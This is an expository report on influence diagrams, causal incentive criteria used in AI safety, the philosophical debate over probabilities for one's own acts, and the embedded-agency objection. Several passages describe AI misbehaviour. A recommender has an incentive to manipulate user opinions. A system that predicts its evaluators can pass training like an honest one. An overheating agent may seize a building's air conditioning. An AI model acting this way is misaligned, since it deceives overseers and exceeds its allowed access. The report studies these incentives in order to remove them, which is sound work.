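# Decision nodes in influence diagrams and the objection from embedded agency

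## What an influence diagram represents

An influence diagram is a graph that represents a decision problem. Its nodes stand for uncertain facts, a decision-maker's choices, and the quantity the decision-maker tries to maximise. Its arrows show what depends on what, and which facts the decision-maker knows when choosing. Decision analysts invented the diagrams in the 1970s as a compact replacement for decision trees. Since 2019, researchers in AI safety have also used them to work out which parts of the world a trained system has reason to influence.

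Every uncertain fact in an influence diagram has a table of probabilities, but the choice has none because the decision-maker sets it from outside the modelled world. Leaving out the table seems harmless when a gambler is choosing a bet. Critics think this approach fails for an embedded agent, which is a physical part of the world it reasons about and may be able to model or change itself. Whether they are right depends on details of the formalism.

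### From probabilities to decisions

A Bayesian network is a set of random variables joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. The variables with arrows into a node are its parents, and each node has a table that gives the probability of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use a textbook case. A burglar (B) or a small earthquake (E) can set off an alarm (A), and the alarm affects whether the security company calls (C). The probability of any complete state of affairs is then a product with one factor per node:

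P(B, E, A, C) = P(B) · P(E) · P(A | B, E) · P(C | A)

If all four variables are yes-or-no, an unstructured table of joint probabilities needs 15 independent numbers. The network needs eight: one for the burglar, one for the earthquake, four for the alarm and two for the call. It needs fewer because some arrows are missing. No arrow runs from burglar to call, so for someone who already knows whether the alarm rang, learning of a burglar does not change the probability of a call.

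An influence diagram adds two kinds of node to a Bayesian network. A decision node, usually a square, is a variable whose value the decision-maker picks. A utility node, usually a diamond, holds a real number that the decision-maker wants to be large. The remaining nodes, drawn as circles, are chance nodes and work as they do in a Bayesian network. An arrow into a decision node, often dotted, is an information link, which means that the decision-maker knows the value of the node at its tail when choosing. The decision-maker has to choose without knowing the value of any node that has no such link to the decision.

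Unlike chance and utility nodes, decision nodes have no tables, because the decisions come from outside the model, as Everitt, Ortega and colleagues note in passing. Each decision node instead needs a decision rule, π(d | pa), which gives the probability of each option d for each combination pa of observed values. A policy is the collection of an agent's decision rules, one for each of its decisions. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, observe that a decision rule has the same form as a probability table. Adding a rule to every decision node therefore turns the diagram into an ordinary Bayesian network, whose joint distribution is the product of all the tables and rules.

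That network determines the policy's expected utility, which is the average of the summed utility nodes over everything that could happen. A policy is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility. The modeller therefore starts with an incomplete network, completes it with each policy in turn, and compares the results. The graph has no node for whoever or whatever makes the choice.

### The mouse and the cheese

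*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. A mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares and makes a choice, D, to go left or right. The floor is icy, so its final position, X, matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square. The utility, U, is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The graph is a chain, D → X → U, with no information links, since the mouse sees nothing before it moves.

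A mouse that chooses right can succeed in two ways. It keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or it slips and the cheese happens to be on the left:

- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70
- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30

A mouse that goes right with probability r has an expected utility of 0.30 + 0.40r. This is largest at r = 1, so the optimal policy is to go right every time, and randomising does not help.

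An information link changes the set of policies. Suppose the mouse can smell where the cheese is before it moves. The modeller gives the cheese's location its own chance node, with an arrow to U and a dotted link to D. A deterministic policy now has to specify a move for each smell, so there are four of them. Always going right still earns 0.70 and always going left 0.30. Walking away from the smell earns 0.25 and following it earns 0.75, so the smell lets the mouse earn 0.05 more than it could without it.

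The chance tables stayed the same throughout this comparison. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) relies on this when it defines the value of information as the gain in attainable utility from adding a link into a decision node. A chance node with a new parent would need a new table, but a decision node has no table to rewrite, so the same model works with and without the link. Leaving the decision node blank is therefore useful, and any proposal to fill it in needs another way to answer questions such as how much an observation is worth.

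### Setting a variable and observing it

A decision-maker needs to know what would happen under each option, which correlations alone do not show. Heckerman and Shachter (1994) illustrate this with smoking and lung cancer in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*. Smokers could have more cancer than non-smokers because smoking causes cancer, or because a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Starting to smoke would raise a person's risk in the first case but leave it unchanged in the second.

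The computer scientist Judea Pearl's concept of intervention separates the two. To intervene on X is to set it to some value x from outside the model, which Pearl writes do(X = x). *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains that the intervention breaks the variable's dependence on its parents. In the product formula, one deletes the factor for X and substitutes x for X in the other factors. To condition on X = x, by contrast, one keeps every factor, discards the cases where X has another value, and rescales the rest.

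Suppose the mouse picks its direction by a fair coin toss. An observer who finds it in the right-hand square should think, with probability 0.75, that it meant to go right. An experimenter who puts it there learns nothing about what it meant to do, so the probability stays at 0.5. Observing a variable gives evidence about both its causes and its effects, while intervening on it changes only its effects. A soft intervention changes the rule that governs a variable instead of setting its value, for instance by salting the ice so that the mouse keeps its footing 95 times in 100.

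In a causal influence diagram, the arrows into chance and utility nodes represent causal influence, so the effects of an intervention travel along them. In an ordinary influence diagram, these arrows need not be causal. Heckerman and Shachter's counterexample is a bet on a fair coin. The chance of winning is one half whether the gambler calls heads or tails, so a diagram with only the bet and the outcome can leave out the arrow between them and still get every probability right. But on any given toss, a different call would have changed the result. Their remedy is a causal condition that matters only downstream of the decisions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues set a stronger condition, that every arrow between non-decision nodes must be causal. Work on AI incentives usually adopts this stronger condition.

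### Decisions over time

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, usually describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the next state depends only on the current state and that action. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw such a process with three steps. In plain characters it looks like this, with S for states, A for actions and R for rewards:

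```
    R1             R2             R3
    ^              ^              ^
    |              |              |
    S1 ----------> S2 ----------> S3
    :            ^ :            ^
    :          /   :          /
    v        /     v        /
    A1 -----       A2 -----
```

The states are chance nodes, the actions are decision nodes and the rewards are utility nodes. The dotted arrows from S1 to A1 and from S2 to A2 are information links, which mean that the agent sees the current state before it acts. The solid arrows represent causal influence. The modeller specifies a distribution for the first state, a transition table P(S2 | S1, A1) that also governs the step from S2 to S3, and a reward for each state. The agent chooses π(A1 | S1) and π(A2 | S2) with the aim of maximising the expected sum R1 + R2 + R3. There is no third action because the process ends before it could affect anything.

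In the running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and the reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. If the agent does not know the rules of its world, the diagram changes only slightly. The unknown rules become additional chance nodes, with arrows into the states and rewards but no information links to the actions. The second action also gets information links from the earlier state, action and reward, because these are now evidence about the rules.

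### The path criterion

An instrumental control incentive is a reason to influence a variable because the variable lies on a causal path from the decision to the utility. The definition requires that controlling the variable would be useful and that the agent's decision can affect it. Earlier work required only the first condition. Carey and colleagues object that, under that test, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no means of doing so. Similarly, the mouse's prospects would rise from 0.70 to 0.75 if it could put the cheese in the right-hand square, but none of its moves affects where the cheese is.

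Carey and colleagues introduce the combined notion through a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. The choice affects students' test results directly, and also indirectly through attendance. Suppose that the best choice is to keep the lecture offline. Now imagine that it stays offline while attendance takes the value it would have had if the lecture had gone online. If the expected test results in this imagined case differ from the real ones, the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. In symbols, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some possible observation pa and some alternative decision d for which

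E[U with X as it would be under d | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

The left-hand side lets the alternative decision affect utility only through X, so it combines two courses of events, one for X and one for everything else. Probability tables are not enough to compute it, because the same random disturbances must apply in both courses. A modeller therefore has to define each variable as a fixed function of its parents and its own disturbance.

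We can answer part of the question from the graph alone. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision D admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path leads from D through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one way of filling in the functions and probabilities produces the incentive. The path is necessary because the two sides of the formula are equal without it. If no path leads from D to X, then X is the same whatever the agent decides, and if no path leads from X to a utility node, then changes in X make no difference to utility. To show that the path is also sufficient, the proof constructs functions and probabilities that produce the incentive whenever the path exists.

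The lecturer can therefore have an incentive to control attendance but not student illness, which affects attendance but is not downstream of the decision. When choosing the first action in the three-step process, the agent can have an incentive to control S2 and S3, but never S1 or R1. The theorem covers one decision at a time, though a modeller can treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision.

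A missing path rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are, but a path that is present shows only that some numbers would create the incentive. If the ice is so slippery that the mouse ends up where it meant to go only half the time, the diagram can still contain the chain D → X → U, but either choice now earns 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The mouse has no incentive to use its choice to control its position, because its choice no longer affects where it ends up. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore use diagrams to assert that an agent lacks an instrumental goal, never that it has one.

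This asymmetry is useful to a designer who wants to remove an incentive. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the opinions influence the clicks, so the path criterion allows an incentive to manipulate opinions. If the designers instead reward the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the original user, the path through the changed opinions disappears, but the system still has a reason to pick posts that the user would like.

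Only the incentive to change the user's opinions goes away. The system may still change them as a side effect, because the criterion covers only influence that serves the utility. The criterion also doesn't measure how strong one incentive is compared with another, and its conclusions are reliable only if someone has first drawn the arrows correctly. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges this dependence on the arrows and adds that causal diagrams cannot easily express causal relationships that change over time. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) classes the method as descriptive because it takes a causal graph as given and derives the incentives from it.

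### Where the diagrams came from and who uses them

Ronald Howard and James Matheson invented influence diagrams in the mid-1970s, and Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, recall how a single drawing replaced the awkward manipulation of decision trees. Their founding paper, *Influence Diagrams*, offered a description that computers could process and people without technical training could read. Researchers in automated reasoning mostly ignored it. Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives*, attributes this to a lack of formal foundations, such as an explicit treatment of independence, which Bayesian networks had from the start. Decision analysts had avoided talking about causes because they lacked a precise definition. Heckerman and Shachter proposed one in 1994, based on which variables would stay the same whatever the decision-maker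 chose, and connected it to Pearl's interventions in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*. Koller and Milch extended the diagrams to several agents in 2001, which made some games much more compact to represent. When landowners build one after another along a new road, for example, the diagram grows linearly with the number of landowners, while the game tree grows exponentially. The arrows in these multi-agent diagrams did not have to be causal, and Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, later introduced a version in which they are. In 2019, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues applied influence diagrams to AI with their incentive criteria, and *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) compared proposals for safe AI by drawing each as a diagram. This work used the diagrams to predict what a trained system would do,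 whereas analysts had used them to help people make good decisions.

Much of the recent work has the same purpose. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes about matters its developers cannot check. In one example, a system answers questions about the weather from reported measurements, so information links run from the measurements to its answer. Sunshine influences the measurements, but the developers do not observe it, so no arrow runs from sunshine to the utility node that represents their feedback. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that uses feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback during training is perfect. A system that has learned to predict how its evaluators will judge an answer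 can pass the same training as an honest one.

Others use the diagrams to study what an agent must know. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents Richens and Everitt's theorem that if an agent's policy is optimal after every intervention on its environment, then for almost all diagrams that meet certain regularity conditions, its behaviour exactly determines the causal structure behind its utility. If the policy is slightly suboptimal, the inferred structure may contain small errors. The theorem assumes that the decision does not change the environment variables that feed into utility, so it does not cover the three-step process above. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language model draws an influence diagram for its own task, with its available actions as the decision nodes. It consults the diagram before acting and revises it as it goes.

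## In what sense the decision lies outside the model

Critics call the decision node of an influence diagram Cartesian, after the philosopher René Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world. The label runs together three claims about a decision:

- It is *unpredicted*: it has no probability before the agent chooses.
- It is *uncaused*: no arrow into it stands for a cause, though information links may lead there.
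- It is *unmodelled*: the beliefs, computations and objective that produce it are not among the variables.

Philosophers have argued for decades over whether decision-makers should treat their choices as unpredicted and uncaused. The objection from embedded agency is mainly about the chooser being missing from the model, so this report uses "Cartesian decision node" to mean a node whose value comes from a chooser outside the model.

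### A smoker's diagram

A smoker has bought cigarettes on eight of the last ten days and is wondering whether to buy a packet tomorrow. Her habit (H) is either strong or weak, and she isn't sure which. It influences whether she buys (B) and, through years of damage to her lungs, whether she has a cough this winter (C). One more packet makes no difference to the cough. Her utility (U) depends on the purchase and the cough.

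```
    H --------> C
    |           |
    v           v
    B --------> U
```

If a modeller erases the arrow from H to B and gives B no table, the result is an ordinary influence diagram in which the purchase has no probability, causes or mechanism. If the modeller then writes P(buy) = 0.8 beside B, based on the smoker's record, the purchase has a probability but still has no causes or mechanism in the graph.

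Alternatively, the modeller can keep the arrow and attach a table in which the smoker buys with probability 0.9 if her habit is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. The purchase now has a cause, but its overall probability is undefined until someone specifies how likely a strong habit is. If that probability is 0.8, the overall probability of buying is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. Either way, the chooser is still not modelled, because the table records how often such smokers buy and no variable represents what this smoker believes or wants.

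Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, goes further with a similar diagram, in which a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Sjölander adds two causes of smoking: the decision theory a person follows and the person's own model of the situation. For people who follow either of the two standard theories, these variables determine the act, and the lesion has no further influence on it. A modeller who adds these variables can no longer claim that the decision is uncaused, but could still leave it unpredicted by not specifying how likely a person is to follow each theory.

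### Cutting the arrows into the choice

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn has defended two principles since the 1970s. "No probabilities for acts" means that a model of someone's decision should contain no probabilities for the acts that person is considering. "Acts are exogenous" means that those acts have no parents in the graph. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, derives the second principle from the first. A node can have parents only if the model has probabilities for it conditional on those parents, and Spohn's ban covers conditional probabilities too. The model would therefore have to omit the smoker's table of 0.9 and 0.4, as well as the overall figure of 0.8.

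What remains is a decision graph, which is a causal graph with no arrows into the act. Spohn identifies decision graphs with what Pearl calls mutilated graphs, and both philosophers obtain them in the same way. They start with an observer's graph, in which the act has causes like anything else. When the observer becomes an agent who can set the act, they treat the choice as an intervention and delete the factor for B:

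- observer: P(H, B, C) = P(H) · P(B | H) · P(C | H)
- agent who chooses b: P_b(H, C) = P(H) · P(C | H)

The deletion can reverse the advice. Suppose the smoker values buying at 4 units and a cough at −30, and that a cough has probability 0.5 with a strong habit and 0.1 with a weak one. An observer who sees her buy should raise the probability of a strong habit from 0.8 to 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9. One who sees her abstain should lower it to 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4. The probability of a cough is then 0.46 if she buys and 0.26 if she abstains, so the expected utilities are:

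- conditioning on the act: 4 − 30 × 0.46 = −9.8 for buying, and −30 × 0.26 = −7.8 for abstaining
- with the arrow cut: 4 − 30 × 0.42 = −8.6 for buying, and −30 × 0.42 = −12.6 for abstaining

Conditioning favours abstaining because abstainers tend to have healthier lungs, but abstaining tomorrow will not make her lungs healthier. With the arrow cut, the probability of a cough is 0.42 whatever she does, so buying is better by the 4 units it is worth to her.

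Pearl distinguishes an "action", which an agent freely chooses, from an "act", which is the same behaviour seen as an event in the world. (Philosophers such as Spohn often use "act" for the thing chosen.) Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, quote Pearl's remark that "actions change the probabilities that acts normally obey". The smoker's record is evidence about acts in Pearl's sense, and he thinks the smoker can set it aside when choosing an action.

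People seem to reason about their choices in this way. *Decision Making via Graphical Models* reviews experiments in which people who believe that one thing causes another expect that acting on the effect will not change the cause. The chapter also acknowledges that some apparent decisions come from habit and may not draw on causal knowledge at all. Cutting the arrow from H to B is therefore more reasonable if the smoker will think about the purchase than if she will make it on the way to work without noticing.

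The observer's graph keeps the arrow into the decision throughout. Calling a decision uncaused therefore describes the graph the agent should use when comparing options, and someone can accept removing that arrow from the agent's graph while believing that every human choice has physical causes.

Spohn's decision graphs are sparser than influence diagrams because they leave out information links as well as causes. The agent's knowledge appears only in a later kind of graph, in which Spohn includes the agent's decision situation as a node.

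### Whether a deliberator can predict its own choice

The philosopher Isaac Levi summed up the case for leaving a decision unpredicted in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak version, on which someone choosing among options does not give any of them a probability of zero or one, from a strong version, on which she gives them no probabilities at all. Blank decision nodes correspond to the strong version.

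Spohn's simplest argument for leaving the probabilities of an agent's own acts out of the model is that they would not affect the choice. People choose the act they like best, however probable it is. The smoker's comparison of −8.6 with −12.6 did not use the act's probability of 0.8. It used 0.8 only as the probability of a strong habit, which happens to be the same number.

Rabinowicz answers that a useless belief can still be harmless. If the smoker had a well-founded forecast yesterday and has learned nothing since to undermine it, it would be odd for her to lose it by starting to deliberate. The forecast may even help her spend less time on options that look unattractive and that she hardly ever takes. Rabinowicz also describes a milder form of the thesis, in which a person keeps the forecast but the part of the mind that chooses has no access to it. That would be enough to justify a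 blank node, and the smoker could leave her record out of the diagram even though she knows it.

#### The argument from betting odds

A more technical argument starts from measuring degrees of belief by bets. Suppose someone is equally willing to buy or sell, for 90, a bet that pays 200 if it rains. Her betting rate is 90/200, so her probability for rain is 0.45. Spohn argues that bets on one's own acts do not yield such a rate, because willingness to make them depends on the net gain rather than the odds.

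The smoker, for example, values buying cigarettes 4 units above abstaining. If she takes a bet on abstaining that costs 10 and pays 15, and then abstains, she gains 5. This is more than the 4 she gives up by not buying, so she should accept. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds but would gain her only 2, so she should refuse it. No single rate describes her willingness to bet on abstaining, so if probabilities are betting rates, she has no probability for it.

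Rabinowicz points out that the argument assumes she is certain to abstain once she has bet on it. A smoker who knows her habits has reason to doubt this. If she takes the bet that costs 10 and then gives in, she ends up with 4 − 10 = −6. If she thinks she would hold out with probability q, the bet is worth 5q − 6(1 − q), which beats buying the packet only if q is above 10/11 (about 0.91). A bet that costs 100 and pays 105 offers the same gain of 5, but q would have to be above 0.99. Once she doubts herself, both the amount she could lose and her forecast of her own behaviour matter again.

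The argument does not need the assumption of certainty. The offer of a bet gives the smoker a new reason to abstain, so it changes the probability it was supposed to measure. Rabinowicz accepts this point but concludes instead that probabilities and betting rates can differ. James Joyce, another philosopher of decision, agrees. Liu and Price report that he thinks the probabilities people give their own acts are hard to measure but not incoherent.

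Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that would in principle avoid the distortion. The smoker agrees on a price for a bet that she will buy cigarettes, with no idea whether she will be assigned the buyer's side of the bet or the seller's, so the bet gives her no motive to buy cigarettes or to abstain. If P is her probability that she will buy them, the buyer's side of a bet that costs C and pays S is worth PS − C to her, and the seller's side is worth C − PS. If she guards against the worse of the two, she will agree only when both are zero, which means that C/S equals P. With P = 0.8 and a prize of 100, that price is 80. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty would be rare in practice.

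#### Levi's argument from empty rules

Levi uses bets for a different purpose. Suppose again that the smoker prefers buying, and that she is offered a bet that she will buy. She can take or refuse the bet with either choice, so she has four options. Buying and taking the bet is at least as good as any other option as long as the bet costs no more than it pays. She should therefore be willing to pay up to the full prize, so her betting rate, and hence her probability for buying, is 1. Levi also holds that an act is not open to someone who is certain she won't perform it. Buying is then her only option, and a rule to choose the best option excludes nothing. Levi concludes that the smoker should not assign probabilities to her own choices, so that such rules are not empty.

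According to Rabinowicz, an agent's willingness to buy and bet together does not show that she would take the bet by itself. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Levi (2007) replies in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that a person with such doubts does not control the act and so is not deciding about it. On this view, a smoker who has resolved to abstain but doubts that she will manage it is predicting what she will do tomorrow. Her options tonight are the things she does control, such as whether to leave her wallet at home.

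This reply protects the argument by narrowing the cases it covers. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) questions the argument even in those cases. A rational person need not be certain that she will choose rationally. Even if she is, she may take a while to work out which option is rational, and until then several remain possible for her. Hájek also denies that being certain she will choose one option makes her unable to choose another. Someone who is sure she will order the red wine can still order the white. Likewise, the smoker can be sure that she will buy cigarettes and still be able to walk past the shop, so the advice to choose the better option does exclude something.

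#### How far the gap spreads

Hájek adds that if the act has no probability, other events must lack one too. Suppose the smoker's partner will be annoyed with probability 0.9 if she buys and 0.1 if she doesn't. If she also thinks the partner will be annoyed with probability 0.74, then her probability for buying has to be (0.74 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.8. So if she has no probability for buying, she can't have one for the annoyance either. Hájek finds it implausible that rational people should have so many gaps in their beliefs.

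Until the modeller supplies a decision rule, the nodes affected by a decision in an influence diagram have probabilities given each choice, but no overall probabilities. This would be a serious problem as a claim about human belief. But the diagram is an unfinished calculation, and using it doesn't require anyone to suppose that the agent's beliefs are equally unfinished.

Hájek also imagines someone who knows a lot about an unnamed person's options and habits, predicts what that person will do, and then discovers that the person is herself. If the smoker had read her own purchase record in an anonymous study, she could have predicted an 80 per cent chance of a purchase. It would be strange if she had to give up that prediction on learning that the record was hers. A defender of the thesis could say that she can keep the prediction but should no longer use it to choose.

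Joyce comes close to that position from the opposite side of the debate. In Joyce's model of deliberation, as Liu and Price describe it, a person grows more confident that she will decide on an act as the act comes to look better, and this confidence is justified because it helps to bring the decision about. Joyce therefore thinks that people need beliefs about their own acts to understand how those acts come about. But Joyce also says that "I am likely to do it, so I should" is always bad reasoning, and that a deliberating agent may ignore the evidence about what she is likely to do. In the abstract of *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce describes this as a freedom to believe what one wants about one's own actions.

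Liu and Price argue that much of the disagreement is about words. Frank Ramsey, who founded the betting approach in the 1920s, would have counted the smoker's growing resolve as an intention, while Joyce counts it as partly a belief. Liu and Price imagine an agent whose phone keeps a running forecast of the agent's behaviour from past purchases and restaurant bookings. Whether the agent "has" a probability for the next choice then depends on whether the phone counts as part of the agent.

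Levi and Joyce both call the probability of an act the agent is deliberating about an epiphenomenon, meaning that it accompanies deliberation without contributing to it. Levi thinks that the agent should do without this probability, while Joyce thinks that she cannot. They agree that the probability of an option should not count for or against it, and that is all an influence diagram requires.

### Tonight's choice and tomorrow's

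Most defenders apply the thesis only to options that someone is deliberating about now. Levi says explicitly that people can predict their own later choices just as they predict other people's, and Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, argues that Spohn's principle is best read as covering only the acts an agent can perform now. Joyce limits the freedom to ignore evidence in the same way. Ramsey thought that someone could ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?", but only by treating her future self as a separate person.

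The smoker's diagram therefore depends on when she decides. If she can decide tonight, the purchase is a decision node, and her record isn't used to evaluate it. If she will decide at the shop, then tonight the purchase is a chance node with a probability of 0.8, and leaving her wallet at home is a decision that could lower that probability. Spohn adds that an action must be under rational control. Someone who expects to brush her teeth tonight is predicting a habit that she could override, so the brushing can still be an action. Spohn calls behaviour outside rational control, such as avoiding a frightening gorge, "just an occurrence to reckon with". A smoker who would buy cigarettes whatever she resolved should therefore draw the purchase as a chance node. Spohn concedes that the line is less sharp in real life, and addiction is an obvious example.

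The restriction to present choices creates a problem for diagrams with several decisions. In the three-step process of the previous section, the agent's second action is still in the future when it takes the first, yet both are blank squares and the modeller optimises them together. Levi objects to this step in decision theory. He argues that choosing a whole plan at the outset is not equivalent to making each choice as it comes, because the agent does not yet control the later choices and may assign probabilities to them. The thesis that deliberation excludes prediction therefore supports a blank node for the present choice, but gives no reason to leave the later ones blank.

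### What the blank node is for

The convention has practical uses whoever is right about self-prediction. One is to mark which interventions are options for the agent. In the smoker's diagram, an intervention that removed her cough would be worth far more to her than a packet of cigarettes, and Pearl's mathematics handles it just as easily. But she can choose only whether to buy the cigarettes, so only the purchase is drawn as a square.

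Missing information links narrow the options further. The mouse could not follow the cheese without smelling it, and similarly, in Spohn's example, someone who has lost his glasses cannot follow the rule of looking wherever the glasses are.

Leaving the node blank also lets the modeller optimise the decision. If B kept its table of 0.9 and 0.4, the smoker's expected utility would be 4 × 0.8 − 30 × 0.42 = −9.4, with no alternative to compare it with. Replacing the table with a rule that always buys gives −8.6, and one that always abstains gives −12.6. These figures do not depend on how likely she was to buy. Conditioning on her choice is less reliable, because if she were certain to buy, calculating the expected utility given that she abstains would require dividing by zero. Deleting the factor for B avoids this problem, so the modeller can evaluate an option that the agent will never take.

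The comparison is sound only if every other table stays the same when the modeller changes the rule at B. This assumption is reasonable in the smoker's case, since her lungs do not respond to how she makes up her mind. The assumption can fail when some other part of the world depends on the mechanism that produces the choice, as it may for an embedded agent.

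## The objection from embedded agency, premise by premise

For an embedded agent, making a decision is a physical process that has effects. A computer working on a hard problem uses electricity and gets hot, whatever answer it reaches. An influence diagram shows the effects of the answer but leaves out the process. The best-known criticism of this omission comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that studies the theory of safe AI.

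### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into pictures. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. He compares what different inputs would produce and enters the one with the best result.

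Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. Her action is a fact about that world, and only one action ever happens, so it is unclear what it means for her to compare it with the others. She is smaller than the world and cannot hold a complete model of it, especially one that includes her own mind in full detail. She is also made of the same materials as everything around her, so her parts can break and she can alter them.

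Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". Garriga Alonso (2019) calls them "Cartesian" in *Embedded Agency*, the abstract of a talk at Cambridge. Demski and Garrabrant's formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run AIXI, so it could not exist in any of the environments it considers.

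An influence diagram puts its decision-maker in Alexei's position. The information links correspond to the screen, and the arrows out of the decision node correspond to the controller. But the decision-maker doesn't need Alexei's other advantages, such as a complete model of the world. The mouse on the ice modelled only the chance of slipping and the likely place of the cheese, and Emmy could draw a diagram that small. The important difference for the decision node is that Emmy's action arises inside the world she is modelling.

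### The charge against the single node

Five years earlier, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) had made a more specific complaint in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. They criticize causal decision theory, which ranks options by what they would cause. Pearl's version of the theory treats each option as an intervention on the agent's action, as a causal influence diagram does. Soares and Fallenstein also count influence diagrams, which AI textbooks call "decision networks", among the theory's applications.

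Soares and Fallenstein object that the theory is incomplete until someone explains how to build the graph. A sufficiently accurate description of the world would contain transistors or neurons whose combined activity amounts to an action, but not the action itself as "an ontologically basic entity". A modeller can draw a boundary around some of this activity and call it the action, but the right boundary is hard to find if, for example, the agent has spread itself over several machines. They also doubt that, once the boundary is drawn, a model that omits the transistors is always enough to identify the best option.

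Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Parts of the modelled world produce the action.
2. A sound recommendation has to take account of every route from the choice to the outcome, including routes through those parts.
3. A decision node has no inner parts.
4. So an agent that follows the diagram can end up with the wrong option.

### Whether the model has to contain the agent's parts

The first premise is uncontroversial as a claim about the world. Spohn and Pearl both accept it, since an act has causes in their observer's graphs. But a model contains only what someone puts into it. The diagram of the mouse has no node for the mouse's brain, and we don't need one to work out which way the mouse should go.

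Soares and Fallenstein need more from a model because they want a general procedure that would take a description of any environment containing an agent and identify that agent's best available action. Nobody could run such a procedure, but it would be meant to show that we fully understand what a good decision is. With no modeller to decide what counts as the agent, the procedure has to find the agent's boundary in a description of physical parts. An analyst who draws a diagram of a recommender system can use judgement to set the boundary, so the premise has much less force there.

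Judgement can fail, though, as it could have in a 2002 experiment that Soares and Fallenstein cite. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection, to evolve an oscillating circuit. In simulation, the algorithm would have evolved an oscillator, but on real hardware it turned the circuit tracks on its motherboard into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A diagram that showed the output as depending only on the circuit's own components would have lacked the most important arrow, the one from those signals to the output.

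### An agent that can overheat

Soares and Fallenstein's example of a troublesome inner part is an agent that might overheat, and some of its actions take more computation than others. They give no numbers, so the ones here are invented for illustration. A demanding plan earns 10 if the agent completes it, but there is a 30 per cent risk that heat shuts the agent down first and it earns nothing. A cooler plan earns 8 for certain.

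If the modeller draws only the choice of plan, D, and the utility, U, and fills in what each plan earns when it works, the demanding plan wins by 10 to 8. Now the modeller adds a chance node, H, for whether the agent overheats, with arrows D → H and H → U alongside the original D → U:

- demanding plan: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7
- cooler plan: 8

The smaller diagram led to the wrong option, as the argument's conclusion implies. But the repair is ordinary, because the modeller needs to know only how often the plan ends in a shutdown, and nothing about individual transistors. Soares and Fallenstein concede that graphical models could plausibly capture problems of this kind, but add that it isn't yet obvious how.

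The numbers also show that the second premise is too strong. If the risk of shutdown were p, the demanding plan would be worth 10(1 − p), which is more than 8 whenever p is below 0.2. A modeller who overlooked a 5 per cent risk would value the plan at 10 instead of 9.5 and still pick the right plan. A sound recommendation needs to account only for routes that would change which option is best, though a modeller may have to investigate a route to find out whether it would.

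Not every important route needs its own node, either. The modeller could leave out H and enter 7 for the demanding plan in U's table, as an average over everything that happens between the choice and the payoff. The model would still give the right choice between the plans, but the modeller would lose the analysis of incentives. With H in the graph, the path D → H → U shows that the agent may have a reason to control its own temperature, perhaps by taking over the building's air conditioning if that is among its options.

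### Opening up a node

A decision node has no inner parts, but neither does any node in a Bayesian network. The alarm node in the burglary example, for instance, leaves out the alarm's wiring. If the wiring matters, the modeller can replace that node with nodes for a sensor, a battery and a siren, each with its own probability table. The finer network can give the same probabilities for burglaries and phone calls as the old one while also covering flat batteries.

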